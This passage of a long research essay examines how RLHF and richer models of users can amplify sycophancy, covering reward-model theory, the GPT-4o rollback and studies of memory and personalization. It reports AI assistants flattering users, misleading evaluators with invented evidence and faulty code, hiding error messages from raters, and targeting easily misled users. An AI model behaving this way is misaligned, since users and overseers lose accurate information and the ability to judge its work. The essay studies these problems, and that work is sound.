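Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the feed. It compared an engagement-based ranking, a chronological feed, and a ranking that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Over two months, researchers analyzed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. The Netflix experiment lacked such weekly surveys, but the three feeds here pursued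 different goals, so this experiment compared objectives.

A platform could combine the two designs by training copies of one recommender on different amounts of data, having them all rank items by the same formula, and regularly asking each copy's users how satisfied they were. If the copies trained on more data predicted engagement better but left users less satisfied, that would be a reversal.

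Such an experiment would have to be large, because the effects are likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction of 0.05 standard deviations, the platform would need answers from about 6,300 people in each group. For a difference of 0.01, it would need about 157,000 in each. Two groups of that size would total less than 4% of the subscribers in Netflix's experiment.

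## Reward models that learn to predict raters, mistakes included

Developers of chat assistants can ask people to compare answers instead of inferring their preferences from clicks. This avoids the problem of videos that are hard to stop watching, but raters can still prefer the worse answer, perhaps because it sounds confident or agrees with the user. A model that learns to predict raters' choices will then learn their mistakes too.

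### From comparisons to an assistant

The usual way to train on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already answer questions, and has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many questions, and raters mark which answer they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, and a larger difference between two scores means that it expects more raters to prefer the higher one.
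3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before.

The reward model stands in for the raters because nobody could read all the answers that the language model writes in the third step.

RLHF assumes that the answer raters prefer is the better one. Occasional mistakes by raters do little harm, because they narrow the vote without changing which answer wins. But if most raters make the same mistake, a reward model that predicts them perfectly will score the worse answer higher.

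### How a mild taste for agreement grows

One such mistake leads to sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In an example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. It can't, so the assistant has to either agree with the user or correct them.

Suppose, to add some numbers, that the original model agrees 20% of the time and that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts the raters perfectly must score agreeing answers about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). If training in the third step works perfectly, the result is

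P_trained(answer) ∝ P_original(answer) × exp(k × score)

where k is how strongly developers reward high scores relative to the penalty for drifting. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41k), or 1.5ᵏ. When k is 5, the assistant agrees 65% of the time, and when k is 10, it agrees 94% of the time. The raters' preference was only 60 to 40, but training applies it over and over.

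The paper's main theorem covers any kind of answer and any pattern of scores:

change in how often the model agrees = Cov(agreement, exp(k × score)) / average of exp(k × score)

The covariance and the average are over the original model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher exp(k × score) on average than other answers. The change also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it had agreed in only 1 of 1,000 answers, training with k = 5 would still leave agreement below 1%.

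The table shows what happens in the muscle example if the reward model is wrong about the raters, again with k at 5.

| Share of raters that the reward model expects to prefer agreement | How often the trained assistant agrees |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 55% | 41% |
| 60% (correct) | 65% |
| 70% | 95% |

A reward model whose estimate improves from 50% to 60% predicts raters better but makes the assistant much more sycophantic, which is a reversal. An improvement from 70% to 60% makes the assistant less sycophantic. As with Ana's digest, the effect of better prediction depends on the starting error, but it also depends on what raters prefer. If 60% of them preferred the correction, an accurate reward model would reduce the assistant's rate of agreement to 3%. Gans similarly concludes that RLHF improves welfare when the learned reward matches true quality and can amplify the error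 when it doesn't.

A second theorem shows that, if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of raters' choices favor them. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when this condition fails. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet agreeing answers score about 0.09 lower on average. Very light training would make the assistant agree slightly less. But with k at 5, the absurd answers nearly disappear, the plausible ones become more common, and the assistant agrees 63% of the time.

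Collecting questions from both sides of a debate doesn't remove this bias, because raters favor whatever the user believes. The paper suggests that supportive answers may feel kinder, or that raters may share the user's misconception. It conjectures that if the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own questions.

The paper proposes correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. A penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias in the muscle example, just as including Bob's craving in the link corrected the inference about smoking. Developers would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect answers that agree with them.

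### What public reward models favor

The same paper measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above factual accuracy. The researchers used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's earlier reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate, then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

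They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

The researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers and didn't control for length, so the scores may partly reflect differences in style or length. For the question of reversals, it matters more that no raters judged these answers, so it's unclear whether the reward models accurately predicted raters who like agreement or made mistakes of their own. The paper cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that supports the first explanation. Raters in that study were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even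 after the researchers accounted for truthfulness.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, and quickly withdrew it because it had made the model too sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, in more technical detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

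OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says they can favor agreeable answers. It believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, which makes this the kind of result that the theory of the second best describes.

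OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good:

- The model did well on standard sets of test questions, including those about its behavior.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy.

None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also trained the model to earn.

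The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, rely more on hands-on testing, and hold back models with behavior problems even when user trials look good.

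This is strong evidence that users' approval can be a poor guide to what is good for them, but it doesn't establish a reversal. The update changed what OpenAI was rewarding, and OpenAI didn't say in either statement whether any reward model had become better at predicting users. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions, so the incident fits the conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy. But OpenAI made too many changes at once for the incident to test that conjecture.

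### More approval, no more correctness

People can also approve of a wrong answer because they fail to spot the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it.

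For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot comparisons and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. The table compares evaluators' judgments before and after RLHF.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
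| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. With the specialized reward model, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests.

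The programming task had too little human data to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness, measured with an average of 34 tests per problem, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A developer seeking the best predictor of raters would therefore have chosen the two simple tests over the full set that defined correctness.

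These results are now mainly of historical interest. The language models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and early 2024. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more mistakes. The 2026 sycophancy measurements showed that RLHF also had a harmful effect on a somewhat newer model, but they concern agreement with users rather than convincing mistakes in general.

### Raters who see only part of the work

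When an assistant runs commands or searches the web, raters may see only its report of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what RLHF teaches an assistant in this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters judge by the Boltzmann rule, but apply it to what the raters believe happened.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install the software CUDA, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the installation failed or that the assistant never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −7, and skipping CUDA is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped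 CUDA, so the rater values the log at −0.7.

| What the assistant does | Average value to the user | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.7 |
| Tries to install it and shows any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries to install it and hides any errors | 1.5 | 4.65 |

RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. A more suspicious rater could prevent this, but only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 71%.

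Lang and colleagues prove that mistakes of this kind take at least one of two forms. In "deceptive inflation", the assistant makes its work look better than it is. In "overjustification", it sacrifices real value to show that its work is good. For example, if a rater suspects that a silent installation never happened, the assistant may learn to print a long log that the user doesn't want.

The proof starts from an identity:

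apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If RLHF prefers some behavior to the best one, that behavior must look better to raters while actually being worse. Either raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the best behavior, which is called deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less, which is called overjustification. This theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

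An accurate account of the rater's beliefs would help in the CUDA example, but better prediction wouldn't, because the reward model could already predict the rater's choices perfectly. If the system were told that the rater suspected a hidden failure 10% of the time, and that skipping CUDA was worth 0, it could divide −0.7 by 0.1 to get a hidden failure's value, −7. It would then teach the assistant to show errors. The estimate of the rater's beliefs has to be fairly good, though. With an estimate of 20%, the system would value a hidden failure at −3.5 and still teach the assistant to hide errors.

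Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about raters' beliefs lead to only small mistakes about their values, as long as the feedback would determine those values if the system knew the beliefs exactly. In the CUDA example, the feedback wouldn't determine them, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Raters' choices therefore can't show whether users would mind that setting when everything works, and some reward functions that fit the feedback would still encourage the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where a reward function that fits the feedback under a correct model of raters' beliefs leads to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF.

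They also tested the idea with a simulated rater in four versions of their examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best behavior in none of them, while a system that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was ambiguous. With real raters, developers would have to find out what each person believes. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only raters' expectations about the features that matter to them.

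### Whether accurate reward models make better assistants

In experiments, more accurate reward models usually produce better assistants. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, each on a copy of the same dataset with a different share of the preferences reversed. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as approximations of it.

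For each attempt, they measured how much of the possible improvement an assistant achieved by that standard. This correlated with the reward model's accuracy at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore accounted for roughly 57% and 41% of the variation in results, so reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different assistants. The correlation also depended on the questions used to measure accuracy. For math problems under PPO, the rank correlation was only 0.15.

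In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) also used PPO to compare four existing reward models of about the same size. They scored the resulting assistants automatically, with higher scores being better.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Score of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | −7.7 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 |

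These figures are for a mixed set of questions. On one set about helpfulness, Pythia-6.9B produced a better assistant than Starling-7B despite being less accurate.

Beaver-7B did worse than chance, and on the helpfulness questions it picked the better answer only 25.4% of the time. A reward model of the same name was one of the three measured for sycophancy, so some of the preference for agreement found there may have come from bad prediction.

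### Accurate but slow to teach

An accurate reward model can also produce a worse assistant for a reason unrelated to raters' mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training can be very slow if the scores vary too little. Reinforcement learning makes answers that score above average more likely, and the further above average they score, the larger the increase. Suppose a language model usually writes one of three answers, and the reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Even if that order is correct, each training step makes the best answer only slightly more likely.

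Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over the answers that the language model tends to write at the start. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant would increase the variance, but developers commonly adjust reward models to a standard scale, as Razin and colleagues did. The problem is then that the reward model uses most of its range on answers the language model hardly ever writes.

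They tested this by treating an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard. They trained five imperfect reward models to predict its preferences and made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect, most varied scores | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Imperfect, least varied scores | 0.314 | 58.7% |
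| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, an imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass through the data, the language model's improvement, as measured by ArmoRM, correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either alone, at 0.94.

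The squeezed reward model trains an assistant slowly, but every preference it teaches is correct. More training would therefore help, whereas more training on raters' mistakes would make the assistant worse. The imperfect reward models lose their advantage in longer training, when the improvement they produce levels off sooner and may turn into a decline. Squeezing does not affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method.

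### Whose judgment counts as accurate

All three experiments measured accuracy against other models rather than human raters. Wen, Lou and colleagues used other reward models as the standard, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, and Liu and colleagues used preferences from the language model GPT-4, which relabeled an existing set of human comparisons. The first two also judged the finished assistants by the same standard, which made it correct by definition. The results show that predicting a good judge more accurately usually helps, but not what happens when the judge makes mistakes.

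Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, did measure accuracy against people's choices. They used a public set of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, the same set that GPT-4 relabeled for Liu and colleagues. Ten language models trained to predict the preferred answers all scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then gave the models four extra facts about each answer: its length, whether it refused the request, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the question. This raised the best score to 0.84.

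Some of these facts probably help a reward model for good reasons, since a toxic answer is usually a worse one. Length is harder to interpret. Raters may like long answers because they contain more useful information, or because they look thorough to someone reading quickly. A reward model that learned to favor length would make an assistant more helpful in the first case, but only more long-winded in the second. Oprea and Bâra's study was about predicting choices, so we can't tell from it which kind of assistant the better predictor would produce.

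## Whether larger models of people make the errors grow

Companies keep training larger models on more data about people, and many chat assistants now remember their users between conversations. If better predictions can do harm when the link is wrong, these systems might serve people worse as they grow. The testable hypothesis is that adding data, parameters or personal context while keeping the same link makes a system predict people better and decide worse. It is false wherever predictions improve without decisions getting worse.

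Comparing a small assistant with a large one doesn't test this, because scale changes more than the prediction of raters. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, 60% of raters preferred an answer that agreed with the user's mistake. Suppose a small reward model puts that share at 55% and a large one gets it right. Suppose also that a small assistant agrees with the mistake 20% of the time before training, while a large one knows more about muscle and agrees only 5% of the time. With the same training as before (k = 5), they end up agreeing this often:

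| | Small reward model | Large reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Small assistant | 41% | 65% |
| Large assistant | 13% | 29% |

The better reward model makes both assistants more sycophantic, as the hypothesis predicts. But sycophancy would fall from 41% to 29% if a company scaled up everything at once.

### Larger assistants

Early measurements of sycophancy disagreed. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with size in Google's PaLM models and that training the models to follow instructions increased it further. Another researcher repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found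 little or no sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites Perez and Wei, among others, for the claim that sycophancy tends to rise with scale, but the models in those two studies are several generations old.

Newer measurements don't show a consistent trend either:

- *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure 18.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 already accepted so many claims as true that it had little room to agree more.
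- In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), stronger models followed wrong hints on hard math problems more often than weaker ones. The older GPT-3.5 never followed them on the hard problems but did so on 24 to 32% of easier ones, so it may simply have been too weak to make a wrong hint look right.
- *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score pictures of fantasy characters, and found the opposite trend. Sycophancy had a correlation of −0.96 with the logarithm of model size.
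- Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with messages that called for disagreement. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

A range that wide suggests that other differences between models, such as how developers trained them, can easily swamp any effect of size.

Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. A model switches to the user's answer only if the user's claim shifts the log-odds by at least the lead its own answer had. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds toward a wrong answer by 2 in both a small model and a large one. If the right answer led by 1 in the small model and by 3 in the large one, only the small model switches. Larger models that know more could therefore look more resistant while deferring to users just as much.

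### Larger reward models and more comparisons

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gave an early reason to expect scale to help. The researchers used one large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. They then optimized a language model's answers against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell as the answers began to exploit the smaller model's mistakes. For best-of-N, the gain followed the formula

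gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If a larger reward model halved β and left α unchanged, the peak would be twice as high and would come at twice the distance. In the experiments, larger reward models did withstand more optimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did something similar for the amount of data. In their model, the gain from M comparisons cannot exceed

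σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and K caps how far training may move the language model. The amount of optimization the data can support grows slowly with the number of comparisons. When p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the limit by only 38%, and only if K is large enough. The same pattern closely fitted experiments that used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

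In both studies, the gold model generates the preferences and also scores the answers, so the link is correct by construction. The results show that scale reduces a reward model's own mistakes, but like the earlier experiments on reward model accuracy, they don't cover mistakes by human raters.

Larger models may not learn every kind of preference better. *WorldPM* (2025) describes preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on 15 million examples from public forums. The larger models were better at spotting deceptive answers and at questions with well-defined right answers, but not at predicting the subjective preferences of small groups of people or AI judges. If raters' taste for agreement is one of those subjective preferences, extra parameters might not help a reward model learn it, in which case the first step of the hypothesis would be false.

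In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were also not consistently better at predicting individual tastes. They created pairs of generally good answers, only one of which met a particular user's needs. The best reward model chose correctly about three-quarters of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat a related 20-billion-parameter model in all three subject areas. Reward models that did better on this test also tended to produce answers that suited users better, which counts against the hypothesis. However, the study judged both the reward models' choices and the answers they produced against the same lists of users' needs.

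A reward model's accuracy on a general test can be a poor guide to how well it trains a language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models with higher scores on the RewardBench2 benchmark tended to train worse language models. Accuracy on questions like those used in training was a better guide.

A reward model can learn a bias from its raters only if they have one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for such a bias in three public sets of human comparisons. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable.

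| Dataset | All claims by users | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. For the invalid claims in the last column, predicting raters better should make a reward model more sycophantic if it's trained on Chatbot Arena and slightly less sycophantic if it's trained on Community Alignment. The researchers didn't train models on these datasets to test this forecast.

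The researchers trained a small language model against an AI judge, using instructions that either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness. The gap in unwarranted agreement between the two versions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. But they had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

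### Preference data that increased both accuracy and sycophancy

The closest thing to a direct test is *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026). They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For about half of the data, nobody judged the answers. The answer from Qwen3-32B was always labeled as preferred, and the answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better.

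To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then objected to the answers and counted how often a model switched to a wrong one. As they added more of the Qwen data, the trained model got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and its sycophancy rose along a closely matching curve. In the full training run, which also included other data, DPO raised sycophancy from 12% to 32%.

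Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model learned this difference. With the Qwen data alone, sycophancy reached 35%, but it fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the labels to prefer the smaller model's answers. Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem, because when exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

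This experiment shows that predictive accuracy and a harmful behavior can grow together while the link stays the same. It doesn't establish a reversal, because the same data may have improved the model in other ways that outweigh the extra sycophancy. The labels also reflected the difference between two AI models, not human mistakes. When GPT-4.1 instead chose the preferred answers from a pool of 23 models, DPO increased sycophancy less than half as much as it did with the full dataset. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment varied the amount of data but not model size.

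### What an assistant remembers about its user

Personal context is a more direct way to improve an assistant's model of someone. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts. The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts, and other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't say or suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

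Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
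| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile contained less information than the full history but had a larger effect in three of the five models. The researchers suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may have mattered more than the facts in the profile. Unrelated synthetic conversations also increased agreement in some models, including by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout.

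Jain and colleagues also asked students how well two of the models had inferred their personalities and political views. Agreement in the advice task was not significantly related to how well the model understood the student's personality. But the better a model understood a student's politics, the closer its explanations of political issues were to the student's own views. For Claude Sonnet 4, each extra point of understanding on a five-point scale was associated with an explanation 0.20 points closer on a four-point scale. This fits the hypothesis if hearing their own views back makes people worse off, which the study didn't measure.

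Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of relevant information about a user from the effect of extra text. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users, each designed to elicit unwarranted agreement with that user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else changed it very little, and a long conversation about science, math and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. The matching profile increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

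This is better evidence that knowing the user matters. However, the researchers wrote each message to suit its user, so the right profile may also have made the message's claim sound more plausible. They describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in real use.

A partial record of the user can do more harm than a full one. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which users expressed misconceptions, and later asked the model a related question. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation. With three commercial memory systems, which store short extracts, the rate ranged from 18.1% to 41.2%. On science questions, the rate never exceeded 4%.

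The researchers mainly blame the extraction, which often kept the user's mistaken claim but discarded the assistant's correction. When the user had accepted the correction, sycophancy with one memory system dropped from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memories could also help when the user had been right. In those cases, a model that originally got a moral question wrong switched to the correct answer at least 72% of the time. The fuller record was safer here, which counts against the simple idea that more personal context makes decisions worse.

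Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models with stored memories and found a median sycophancy failure rate of about 97%. We can infer little about ordinary use from this figure, because they searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a model as failing if any of three replies failed. In the two model families where they compared sizes, using a larger model made little difference.

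The researchers also varied how many memories reached the model by changing how closely a memory had to match the question. The strictest setting reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but the assistant then failed to use helpful memories in 97% of the cases that called for them, up from 20%.

Training on user feedback could make knowledge of users more dangerous. In simulations from 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chat models to earn good feedback from users, a small minority of whom could be misled. The models learned to identify those users from what they wrote and mislead them, while behaving normally with almost everyone else. A model that couldn't tell users apart would have gained less from misleading them, because the majority would have given it bad feedback. This supports the hypothesis more directly than the memory studies do, but the users were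 simulated.

### Models of human behavior in general

Some models are built to predict people's behavior across many situations, not to serve anyone in particular. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described one called Centaur in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in nearly every experiment.

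Centaur predicts behavior and doesn't separately estimate what people want. But participants in many of the experiments learn what each outcome is worth, so its predictions could in principle be used to infer preferences from choices. An engineer could describe the same task with different payoffs and see which payoffs made a person's choices most probable.

This would work only if Centaur's forecasts responded properly to the payoffs, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found that Centaur could still predict choices well after they removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, so it may rely partly on patterns in participants' earlier choices. Such a model could forecast behavior very accurately but make similar forecasts for people with opposite goals, in which case its forecasts would be little help in inferring a person's goals. It is still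 unclear whether Centaur can help a system infer values.

Recommender models trained on users' histories have grown too. In 2024, researchers at Meta reported that a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters improved results in live tests by 12.4%, but their measures were of engagement and consumption. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) examines how the prediction error of language models falls as they grow. The paper fits the formula

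error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that neither can remove. For general text, the number of parameters mattered most. For histories of what users had interacted with, data mattered far more and extra parameters contributed very little. If this pattern is typical, companies will improve their forecasts of users mainly by watching them more.

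Lower prediction error and higher engagement support only the first half of the hypothesis because, as in the Netflix experiments, they don't show whether users were better off.

### Learning to report what a person would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave a theoretical reason to expect trouble in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers also train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the training answers by looking at the camera footage.

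Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the system has worked out about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their reports differ if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

A better model of people makes the human simulator more competitive with the direct translator. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get 30 wrong because the footage misleads them. The direct translator matches the other 970 answers. A human simulator with a crude model of people might match only 900, so training would favor the translator. With an excellent model of people, the simulator could match all 1,000, and training would favor the simulator. Even if people made no mistakes during training, the data would give no reason to prefer the translator, because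 both reporters could match every answer.

This would be a true reversal, but the argument for it is theoretical. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* describes something similar, though it examines only eight failures. In each, a strong model worked out the right answer to a math problem, noted that the user's hint was wrong, and gave the hint as its answer anyway. These cases don't show that a better model of people caused the wrong answers.

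Knowing more about people could also improve an assistant's decisions. Language models learn from what people write about regret, addiction and broken resolutions, as well as from descriptions of what people do. A capable model may therefore represent the difference between what Bob does and what he wants, and an assistant could use the model to estimate what he wants. The model may also have learned some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people use to judge each other's wishes.

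*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can use what they know about someone's state of mind. In one story, a shopper picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside. The best models recognized more than 95% of the time that people in such stories were unaware of the problem. But most did much worse at predicting what those people would do next, such as paying for the chips, and worse still at judging whether that behavior was reasonable. OpenAI's o1-preview was the only one of 21 models to predict behavior correctly more than 80% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

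Those models could identify what someone believed without using that belief to predict what the person would do. An assistant might likewise identify that Bob wants to quit smoking and still offer him a cigarette, because nothing in its training connected the two.

If developers train a model on human ratings of its answers about what people want, they also run into the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe. Most raters would probably accept that a long-term smoker wants to quit, so a model that had learned to predict the raters would say that Bob wants to quit, even if he would rather keep smoking.

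## Repairing the link instead of the prediction

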